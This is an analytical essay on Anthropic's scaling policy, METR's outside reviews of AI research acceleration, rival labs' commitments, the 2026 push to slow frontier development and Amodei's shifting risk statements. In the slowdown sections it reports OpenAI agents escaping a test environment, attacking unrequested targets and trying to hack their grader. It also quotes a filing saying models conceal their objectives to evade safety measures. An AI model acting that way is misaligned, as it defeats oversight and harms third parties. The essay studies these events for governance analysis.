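Anthropic's promise of outside evaluation has held up better, and METR's reviews have sometimes been critical. In May, METR (2026) examined how Anthropic's February risk report dealt with automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too crude to show much about the risk.

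The terms of outside reviews have varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their October review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers made small changes after hearing from the company but kept their conclusions.

METR's largest study began that August and lasted eleven weeks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team looked at internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed roughly fifteen employees. METR published the results on 5 November. Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

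The estimate is rough. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9 times the old pace. Other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave 1.1 to 2.9, and the team said that an overall figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. Including other companies' models lowered the benchmark estimate to 1.4. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation, and subjectively estimated AI's share of the current speed-up at about 80%. The findings apply mainly to tasks with clear answers, and progress on open-ended work could be slower.

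METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, which covered the company's models as of 15 July. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two and said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned toward thinking the models hadn't crossed it.

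Anthropic's public wording was literally true, because 1.97 is less than 2. But the company left out what readers most needed to know, which was that it doubted which side of the threshold it was on.

### What it means to cross the threshold

Anthropic's policy sets out two ways to cross the threshold. One is to have models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company does not think is close. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. For this, Anthropic must observe or expect AI to improve at twice the rate it would without much help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it ever sustained over a long period without that help. Automated research must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to speed up further if it continues.

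Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double that pace, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year, as much as in two normal years. If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which normally takes three years.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) extends the calculation. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and the computers for their experiments matter equally. In this model, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress without extra computers would take nine times as much labour (three squared). She put the true figure at perhaps ten, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.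 In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about twelve times as fast. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence, but Cotra's model at least shows that a twelvefold speed-up in people's own work could be compatible with only a doubling of the company's progress.

On 6 November Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's lawyers and executives were then revising the prospectus for its stock market launch. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a large acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's study and nine days before the launch, it said it had met the threshold, "based on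 what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...". It said it had not relied on observations of current models. On 9 November it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself.

Counting expectations is one of the policy's better features. Benchmarks show how fast research was going some months ago, so a company that waits for them will react late. But a forecast is much harder for outsiders to check than a test result. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website, so the first people to learn that it had crossed the threshold were those who read amended securities filings.

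### What the policy then required

The July text requires Anthropic to take several measures at the threshold, but not to stop. The company must keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for signs of sabotage or theft by people or models. It plans ambitious security research, regular checks of Claude's alignment that draw on interpretability, and tests of its safeguards that are meant to find more holes than the outsiders it pays to look for them. It must also report on all this and submit the reports to at least one disinterested outside reviewer. Since it publishes a risk report every three to six months, the next one is due by February 2027.

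In that report, Anthropic has to state whether it believes it meets the standards it recommends to the industry. At this threshold, those standards include a strong argument that even an employee with full access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

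Version 2.2 had a similar threshold, for models able to cause a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. For such models it required, at a minimum, security that would protect them from theft by states. If that version had still been in force in November, Anthropic would have had to show that it had such security, pause, or invoke its exception for reckless rivals. Under the new version, Anthropic told investors that it was "evaluating the implications" and that more reports would follow. By late November it had delayed its next big training run, but it did not present the delay as an RSP requirement.

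METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence the 10 November announcement relies on. It also includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI is now the main cause of the speed-up, and its analysis of what might slow progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gave Anthropic credit for allowing the study at all, but wanted Congress to demand the full version.

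Anthropic told METR that it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for carrying out the RSP, conceded that this made METR's work harder to check. Anyone worried about a race would have good reason not to publish a method for doubling the speed of AI research, but a company that simply wanted to keep its lead would give the same explanation. METR's access partly solves the problem, since an outside organization with no shares in Anthropic has seen the evidence. But METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

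### OpenAI's promises

OpenAI made a bolder promise in its Charter of April 2018. It worried that the last stage of building human-level AI might become a race with no time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building such AI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

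OpenAI kept the Charter on its website through 2025, but it has never stopped competing. Either it thinks the condition has not been met or it no longer considers itself bound. OpenAI can easily avoid the condition, which applies only if it concludes both that a rival is ahead and that the rival can be trusted. Zarkesh pointed out that Anthropic has a motive to think badly of its competitors, and the Charter gives OpenAI the same motive.

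OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to the RSP, is more specific. The April 2025 version sets a "critical" threshold for AI that improves itself. OpenAI would reach it if it had an AI agent that outperforms the best human research scientists, or if AI let it, for several months running, produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. It would then have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI kept a rule of the kind Anthropic later gave up, but its speed threshold is a factor of five, while Anthropic's is two. METR's estimate for Anthropic would fall far below OpenAI's threshold.

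Under the framework, OpenAI also "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall danger, and it must still be more protective than the other developer. These conditions are fairly strict, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. By early 2026 the two largest safety-minded developers both had written policies that allowed them to depart from their own standards because of another company's behaviour.

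### A rule that never bound, or a promise not worth making alone

Critics have a good deal of evidence for saying that a rule which changes when it starts to bind was never a rule. Anthropic narrowed its security standard days before it had to meet it, dropped the unilateral commitment as its models approached the next threshold, and then crossed a threshold without having to stop. When Anthropic described what the RSP had achieved by February 2026, it mentioned no release that the policy had delayed or cancelled. That April, in its best-known act of restraint, it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, but it said the RSP had not required this.

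Anthropic's defenders can answer that the policy did constrain the company when compliance was manageable. To meet ASL-3, its engineers built filters that detect and block dangerous requests, and Anthropic says the approaching deadline made them work faster. A company that meets such a deadline doesn't need to cancel a release, so the absence of cancellations is weaker evidence against the policy than it looks. Stronger evidence would be a model that was released when it should have been held back under the old rules. METR's reviews come closest to identifying one, but even METR concludes that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe.

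Defenders can also say that one company's promise to stop is pointless if rivals carry on. This is plausible but untested. When Anthropic gave up its promise, it conceded that this situation had not arisen, and the old policy already had an exception for it. Anthropic could have kept the rule and used the exception if a careless rival pulled ahead. It would then have had to show that a particular rival was about to do something dangerous. Under the new policy, it is obliged to wait only if there is clear evidence that it is in the lead.

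METR's estimate also partly supports Anthropic's point that thresholds are hard to apply. The best estimate was almost exactly double the old pace, with a margin of error running from hardly any acceleration to nearly triple. If a rule had required all development to stop at double the old pace, whether it took effect would have depended on the choice of benchmarks. But the same uncertainty is a reason to set an earlier and milder threshold, which Anthropic says might be sensible, or to slow down as the estimate rises instead of waiting for it to pass a fixed number.

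The two readings imply different behavior if Anthropic gets clearly ahead. If it gave up the old promise only because stopping alone is futile, it should be willing to delay when it has a real lead, as the policy still requires. If it abandons rules whenever they become burdensome, it will keep concluding that the evidence of a lead isn't clear enough. For now, outsiders can't easily tell which reading is right, because METR's study covered only Anthropic. No comparable study shows how fast OpenAI or Google is improving its unreleased models, so Anthropic can honestly say that it doesn't know whether it is ahead.

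## Whether a careful company restrains its rivals or speeds them up

Anthropic now promises to wait only if its rivals are far behind or equally careful, so a lot depends on whether it can make them more careful. Amodei says it can, through a "race to the top" in which recruits, customers, the press and published methods all push rivals to match a careful company. But a company's success also gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Anthropic could easily be having both effects, and the case for building AI depends on which is larger.

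### Recruits, customers, the press and published methods

Amodei says most about recruits. He claims that rivals take an interest in whatever drew recruits to Anthropic, but he names no practice, company or date to support this, so outsiders have only his word for it. Even an interested rival that keeps losing engineers can offer more money instead of adopting the practice, and Karpf writes that Anthropic's competitors already offer top engineers eight- or nine-figure salaries. Mowshowitz worries that some candidates praise a practice mainly to look like a good fit at Anthropic, which gives other companies a false idea of how much recruits care about it. That false idea could still lead rivals to adopt a good practice, but they would presumably notice the mistake eventually.

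Amodei makes a weaker claim about customers, saying that something similar sometimes happens with them. Businesses want models that keep secrets and follow instructions, so competition should push every developer toward that kind of safety with or without Anthropic. Competition does much less to reduce dangers to people other than the customer, since a bank, for example, has no commercial reason to pay extra for a model that won't help a stranger make a weapon. Some customers even oppose caution, such as the four subscribers who sued Anthropic and its rivals in September 2026 over their plans to slow down.

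The press can shame a company mostly over things that readers notice. Meta published no scaling policy until February 2025, almost a year and a half after Anthropic, with little visible harm to its business. Press coverage of Coxon's resignation in September 2026 had far more effect, putting every leading developer under pressure within days. But Coxon was criticizing Anthropic, so this is not a clear example of rivals following Anthropic's lead.

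A company's influence on its rivals is easiest to trace through published methods, because researchers cite each other. In October 2023 Anthropic's interpretability team used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to extract thousands of recognizable concepts from a language model. The next summer, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published work applying the tool to much larger models. Anthropic's research clearly influenced its rivals, although independent researchers had reported a similar result a few weeks earlier. The model in Anthropic's paper was tiny, so this example doesn't show that a company needs frontier models to have such influence. This kind of influence is also easier to have, because rivals don't have to slow down to use a better research tool.

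### Scaling policies and coding tools

The best-known case of imitation is the scaling policy. Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed with its own framework in May 2024. Anthropic counts the other companies' frameworks among its policy's successes.

Governments were also asking companies for safety policies, though. Britain held the first international summit on AI safety in November 2023 and asked the leading developers to publish theirs beforehand. OpenAI said in October that it was writing one. In May 2024, days after Google DeepMind published its framework, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI published theirs that month. The idea wasn't purely Anthropic's either,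 since METR, which evaluates AI models, had been developing it and had advised the company.

The order in which the companies published is still informative. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which compete with Anthropic for safety-minded researchers, published well before the deadline, while Meta and xAI, which compete for them much less, waited for the deadline. This pattern fits Amodei's claim about recruits, but it would also appear if the founders of OpenAI and DeepMind were more worried about AI's dangers. The two explanations are hard to separate because such founders attract staff who share their concern.

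Rivals copy Anthropic's products too, and at least as quickly.

| What Anthropic did | Who followed | What else was pushing them |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted a scaling policy, September 2023 | OpenAI after three months, Google DeepMind after eight | Two government summits; METR's work on the idea |
| Released Claude Code, a coding agent for the command line, February 2025 | OpenAI after two months, Google after four | Programmers wanted such tools, and models had become good enough |
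| Promised to embed outside evaluators, September 2026 | OpenAI promised the same within hours | An escape by OpenAI's own agents; Coxon's resignation; talk of new laws |

Three cases can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that Anthropic's example can push rivals toward both safety and speed. Rivals may also copy its loopholes. Anthropic had added the exception for reckless competitors to its policy, and in April 2025 OpenAI added a similar clause to its own. Nobody has shown that OpenAI got the idea from Anthropic. But anyone who credits Anthropic with OpenAI's framework because of the timing should, for the same reason, hold it responsible for OpenAI's clause.

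### The model that Anthropic held back

Anthropic has shown restraint that put it at some disadvantage. It trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and could have released it months before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. In Anthropic's LessWrong thread the following March, one reader credited the company with passing up the investment and publicity, and pointed out that the wave of hype came from OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT.

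Another reader answered that word of Claude's abilities had reached OpenAI anyway, and put about 30% on OpenAI having developed ChatGPT largely because somebody there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. Later reporting supports a version of this. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel wrote in The Atlantic in November 2023 that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had spread inside OpenAI, and that its leaders then told staff to launch a chatbot within weeks. If that is right, Anthropic's unreleased chatbot sped up the launch of ChatGPT.

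A commenter in the thread ranked a company's options from best to worst by how much each speeds up the field: building nothing, building something in complete secrecy, building something that competitors learn about, showing it off in public, and selling it. Anthropic was in the middle of this ranking in 2022 and at the bottom by March 2023, when it opened Claude to customers. Others in the thread added that knowing something is possible is often most of what a competitor needs to reproduce it, and that a company can do something very bad even if it had worse options.

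A reader in the thread called Anthropic's restraint "objectively quite impressive" but already feared that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers that claimed to care most about safety, were speeding up AI by racing each other. The reader guessed that people inside Anthropic felt the race was out of their control, and thought finding a way to slow it should be one of their top priorities.

### Claude 3 and the place at the front

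An Anthropic employee had told the same reader that the company wanted to be near the front of the pack but not "at the actual front", to avoid making the race worse. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on most of the tests the company reported. If the release broke an understanding with early investors, that bears on Anthropic's honesty, but it affected the race only if it made anyone else go faster.

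Defenders said that a small lead on selected tests, a year after GPT-4 came out, could hardly speed up the field. Critics replied that rivals respond when they appear to have fallen behind, whatever the test results, and that early users did find the model noticeably better. Neither side cited a competitor that had moved up a release. OpenAI released GPT-4o two months later, but it must have started work on that model long before.

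Anthropic's commercial success is the stronger evidence of acceleration. By September 2026, Karpf was describing the company as winning the AI race, with two profitable quarters in a row and a potential market of $30 trillion to show investors. If Anthropic persuades investors that AI is worth that much, they have a reason to fund its competitors too.

### The call for a slowdown

The slowdown of 2026 began in July, when a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face. In August OpenAI said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of the risk of cyberattacks. Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Three days later, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Altman had told staff he was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers.

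Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the next day, 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He thought that this process, if unrestrained, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. Second, in the Hugging Face attack, the agents had attacked targets that nobody asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He urged every company to act as if the accident had been its own, since milder ones had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

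He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

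Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators immediately, without waiting for anyone else. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that the company offered them desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found. Evaluators make it possible to verify a slowdown, but they don't slow anyone down by themselves. The steps that would limit speed needed other people's agreement. Amodei stressed that pacing didn't mean halting training. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment work.

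### How rivals responded

Musk replied within hours that "Dario is right". *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that he also repeated his view that human-level AI is a greater danger to humanity than nuclear weapons. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes Anthropic as a major customer for the data centres of Musk's company SpaceXAI, formerly xAI.

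Altman agreed the same day. He wrote in a post that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI in recent weeks, called embedded evaluators "a great idea" and said that OpenAI "will do the same" (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Two days later, he wrote that pacing didn't mean stopping and that progress would remain fast (凤凰网, 2026, *OpenAI CEO详谈放慢AI发展脚步原因*, in Chinese). He thought the benefits of a slower pace outweighed its drawbacks, and that competitive pressure could not excuse recklessness.

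Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. Jensen Huang of Nvidia did not, and President Trump rejected the idea, calling efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy". Berkowitz quotes the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, who said Amodei wanted to stop open-source AI and concentrate economic and technological power "with Anthropic".

### The antitrust suit

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict supply, and a joint slowdown can look like such an agreement. Amodei had therefore asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some conversations about safety. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". European companies can't ask for one, according to Constantin, because the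 EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004.

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of all such subscribers in the country. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they accuse the companies of making an illegal agreement, largely on 12 September, through Amodei's essay and the other leaders' public replies. They say the agreement reduces the value of their subscriptions by making AI progress slower than it would have been under competition. They don't object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer said that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

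The plaintiffs have to show that an agreement existed. Each company may slow down by itself, and courts don't usually infer an agreement just because competitors act alike. The clearest promise matched on 12 September was to let evaluators in, which doesn't restrict what subscribers get. But the suit makes direct coordination riskier. The race to the top has an advantage here, because a company that copies a rival's good practice on its own initiative hasn't agreed to anything.

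### Whether the companies should govern themselves

Karpf shares the plaintiffs' distrust of private arrangements. He compares embedded evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron, and cites a critic who says Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. He would rather see the Federal Trade Commission enforce the law more aggressively and hold companies liable for the harm their products do.

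Karpf is right that voluntary evaluators are a weak check. METR has criticized Anthropic in public, but Anthropic could have vetoed at least one of METR's reviews. Karpf is less fair when he says that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. Even in September, Amodei called on governments to require other frontier companies to accept evaluators, and in November he proposed much stronger rules.

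### What the November essay added

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release. Government or licensed testers could block a release or even internal training. Companies would have to let evaluators work inside them, and could not train or deploy models beyond set levels of capability unless safety and security had kept up.

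The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. After a company built a significantly more capable model, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using the model to improve the next one, and a government agency could extend the wait. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let AI build its own successors without human involvement.

Anthropic also took several steps alone, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. It delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January, stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and began moving over 100 more technical staff to safety and security. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable, though safety researchers can use it immediately. Amodei described these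 steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, and said no incident had caused the training delay.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström calculates that the shorter wait, 14 days per generation of Claude, would add only 84 days if there are six more generations before people lose the ability to stop AI. He thinks even that is generous, because the total would be that high only if nobody made any progress during the waits. His main objection is that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its rivals do too. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever others do.

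The effect of the wait also depends on the time between models. Suppose Anthropic now needs 120 days to build each generation (an invented figure). A 14-day wait would add at most 12% to that, while the proposed law would add 50% to 75%. If the company is working at twice its old pace, as METR estimates, the 14-day wait would still leave it at about 1.8 times the old pace.

The training delay is a bigger sacrifice. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). The leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks could be a large part of Anthropic's lead, or all of it. OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*), which is much easier than matching the delay.

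### Leadership, or a leader asking for a slower race

A company in the lead has a reason to want everyone to slow down, because it stays ahead if all developers lose the same amount of time. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This could explain why Anthropic asked for a slowdown, but it doesn't explain why its rivals agreed.

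The accident may have frightened them, and OpenAI had particular reason to worry because the agents were its own. The large developers might also all gain from rules that burden smaller companies and open-source models, which is close to Palihapitiya's accusation. Or they may have agreed because it required little of them, since nobody who endorsed pacing on 12 September had to give up a model or a customer that day.

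If Anthropic was leading in Amodei's sense, its rivals should have done something they wouldn't have done otherwise. The evidence for this is weak on slowing down, since OpenAI had slowed Astra a month earlier and had been discussing the subject for weeks. It is much stronger on evaluators, where Altman took up Anthropic's proposal within hours, in nearly the same words, and said he was doing so. This is the clearest dated case of a rival following Anthropic, though at that point OpenAI had only promised to act.

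OpenAI has set an example too. Amodei's November essay credits it with a new way of measuring progress, the perplexity figures it now publishes. If good practices spread from whichever company tries them first, safety benefits, but Anthropic's argument that it needs to be ahead is weaker.

Anthropic's conduct in November fits the charge of self-interest less well. A company that only wanted to preserve its lead would have waited for its rivals to commit before delaying its own training run. By going first, Anthropic risked losing ground, though outsiders can't tell how much because only Anthropic knows when it would otherwise have been ready to start. Nolan (2026) also reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news.

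### The nearest thing to a world without Anthropic

Nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic, so we can't confirm its defenders' claim that OpenAI would have been more reckless or its critics' claim that ChatGPT would have come later.

Comparing companies gives a little evidence about whether recruits drive the race to the top. If they do, the companies that lose the most people to Anthropic should copy its practices soonest, and they should copy the practices recruits mention more than the ones recruits ignore. Anthropic could make this testable by publishing anonymous counts of the reasons candidates gave and when they gave them. Researchers could then check whether rivals changed their practices afterwards, excluding changes a government had already demanded.

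Internal records would be better evidence. OpenAI's internal messages from autumn 2022 could show how much Anthropic's unreleased chatbot influenced the decision to launch ChatGPT. If the antitrust suit lasts long enough for the plaintiffs to demand documents, they may learn why each company endorsed pacing in September 2026 and whether it had decided to do so before Amodei wrote.

Anthropic's training delay is the closest thing to an experiment, because one leading developer has slowed down on its own for a stated period. If rivals delay their own training runs or adopt the 14-day wait, the race to the top will have passed its hardest test so far. If they bring their releases forward, Anthropic will have lost ground without slowing the field. But developers keep their training schedules secret, so outsiders would have to learn from the embedded evaluators whether a rival had changed its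 plans.

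## Whether the stated risk changes with the audience and the money

Most people will never see a developer's training schedule or an evaluator's notes, so they learn how dangerous AI is mainly from the companies' leaders. Those leaders talk to very different audiences. Dario Amodei has discussed the danger with senators, podcast hosts, television viewers and people thinking of buying Anthropic's shares. His honesty depends on whether he gives them all the same estimate.

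### Amodei's estimates, 2023 to 2026

When Amodei testified to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023, he grouped AI's dangers by when they might arrive and spent most of his time on those in the next two or three years. He saw a "substantial risk" that by then AI would let many more people carry out large biological attacks. He also said that highly autonomous systems could threaten humanity in the longer term, but gave no probability.

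That October, on Logan Bartlett's technology podcast, he put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. The estimate covered models misbehaving, people or countries misusing them, and conflicts that AI might set off. At an Axios event in Washington in September 2025, he gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly".

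Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, describes the 10% to 25% range as Amodei's probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei's own description on the podcast was broader. His definition of catastrophe would include a war that set civilization back a century, even if most people survived. Someone could consistently put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the chance of extinction at 4%. Quoting the range as a chance of extinction makes Amodei's later answers look more inconsistent than they are.

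In his essays, Amodei mostly describes the risk in words rather than numbers. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called it "deeply unclear" whether our institutions are mature enough for the power that AI will bring, but wrote that he believed deeply "in our ability to prevail". He also complained that some of the "least sensible voices" had dominated the worry about AI in 2023 and 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that in an emotional podcast interview that July, he was angry at people who called him a doomer.

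Amodei's statements differ most within a single weekend in September 2026, just after Jacob Coxon resigned. In an essay published that Saturday, he wrote that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong", which implies that the risk is more than negligible. The line headed PBS News' report *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). Around the same time, CNN's Anderson Cooper asked him, "Do you earnestly believe that AI could kill all humans?" Nate Soares, writing as So8res, reports that Amodei responded by discussing what Coxon had meant, and came closest to an answer when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

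Soares is a critic who chose the clip to make a point. Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?* (2026) reported a different line from the same interview, that Amodei agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. CBS ran another interview that Sunday. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quoted his charge that "For too long the industry lied" about the risks, and in the interview he also said, "We need to slow down."

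Amodei could have answered yes to Cooper's question. Evan Hubinger, who works for him, had written days earlier that people at Anthropic "really do earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone, and Cooper's question used nearly the same words. By Soares's account, Amodei was describing the chance of things going wrong at all, which he had put at 25% a year before. If he had been describing only extinction, it would be a fair defence that a 4% chance isn't all that high.

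He may have become more hopeful since then, or he may not consider 25% high. People mean very different things by such phrases. In 1951 the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind when they agreed to call a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

| Date | Audience | What Amodei or Anthropic said | What it referred to |
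|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Senators | "Substantial risk" within two to three years | AI helping many more people carry out biological attacks |
| October 2023 | Podcast listeners | 10% to 25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilization, from misaligned AI, misuse or conflict |
| September 2025 | A policy audience in Washington | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| January 2026 | Readers of his essay | "Deeply unclear" whether institutions are mature enough | Society's ability to handle powerful AI |
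| September 2026 | Readers of his essay | Slowing down could "greatly reduce the risk" | Something going seriously wrong |
| September 2026 | CNN viewers | "Not all that high" | The chance that things go wrong |
| September 2026 | CBS viewers | "We need to slow down" | The pace of AI development |
| 26 October 2026 | Prospective shareholders | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks" | Advanced AI without appropriate safeguards |
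| 30 November 2026 | Readers of his essay | The risk can become "very small" | What remains if developers make the right choices |

Amodei was calm on one network and alarmed on another within the same few days, so the idea that he soothes the general public doesn't fit. The question he is answering seems to matter more. He hedged when Cooper asked him outright whether everyone might die, but when he chooses the subject, he calls the danger serious and asks for something specific. That June, for example, he asked for government power to "block deployment of unsafe technology", in Good Morning America's *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI* (2026). *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that in November 2025 he had told Cooper on another programme that AI needed more regulation and that technology executives should have less say over its future.

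That is a guess from very few cases, and Amodei has given so many interviews that anyone could pick quotations that make him sound calm or frightened. AI also changed enormously over these three years, so an honest person's estimate of the danger should have changed too. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to collect every interview from a given period, remove anything that identifies the audience, and ask readers to rate how much danger each answer conveys. Nobody seems to have done this for Anthropic or its rivals.

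### How the prospectus words the danger

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US securities regulator. After Coxon's resignation, financial journalists wondered how the lawyers would handle the risk of extinction in the prospectus. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) calls it "a doozy of a risk factor" and tries to draft one.

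In an SEC filing that investors could read on 26 October, Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the whole sentence, which limits this danger to cases where developers do not build and run such systems "with appropriate safeguards, oversight, and security measures".

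In this sentence, Anthropic reports other people's concerns without saying whether it shares them, and gives no probability. Read literally, the sentence gives investors who trust the company's safeguards no reason to worry. But elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic admits that its safeguards "are incomplete", that people have already got around them and that they may fail again. Together, the two passages imply that the condition for catastrophe is already partly met, but Anthropic leaves investors to make that connection themselves.

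Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic wrote more bluntly that AI systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale", and that its best models had shown abilities that could help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. In a passage that Nolan quotes, it also warned that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline". This is a serious admission because Anthropic justified itself in 2023 partly by its plan to tell safe models from ones that only look safe. Anthropic added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic accident.

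Zvi Mowshowitz still thinks Anthropic played the danger down "quite a lot". Mowshowitz complains that the document mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. Nolan calls the same document "perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures ever seen" from a company trying to go public. The two are judging it by different standards. Anthropic's warning is extraordinary compared with those of other companies selling shares, which don't usually mention the end of humanity, but mild compared with what Hubinger wrote in September or what Amodei has said when putting numbers on the risk. Mowshowitz's comparison is the useful one for judging whether Anthropic tells investors what it tells everyone else.

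The length of the risk section is a poor measure of how much of it concerns safety. Nolan counted about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300, and 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) gives the full length as 338. But the 虎嗅网 article counts only nine risk factors about safety, six of them about AI itself. Much of the rest covers risks that any large technology company faces, such as competition and regulation.

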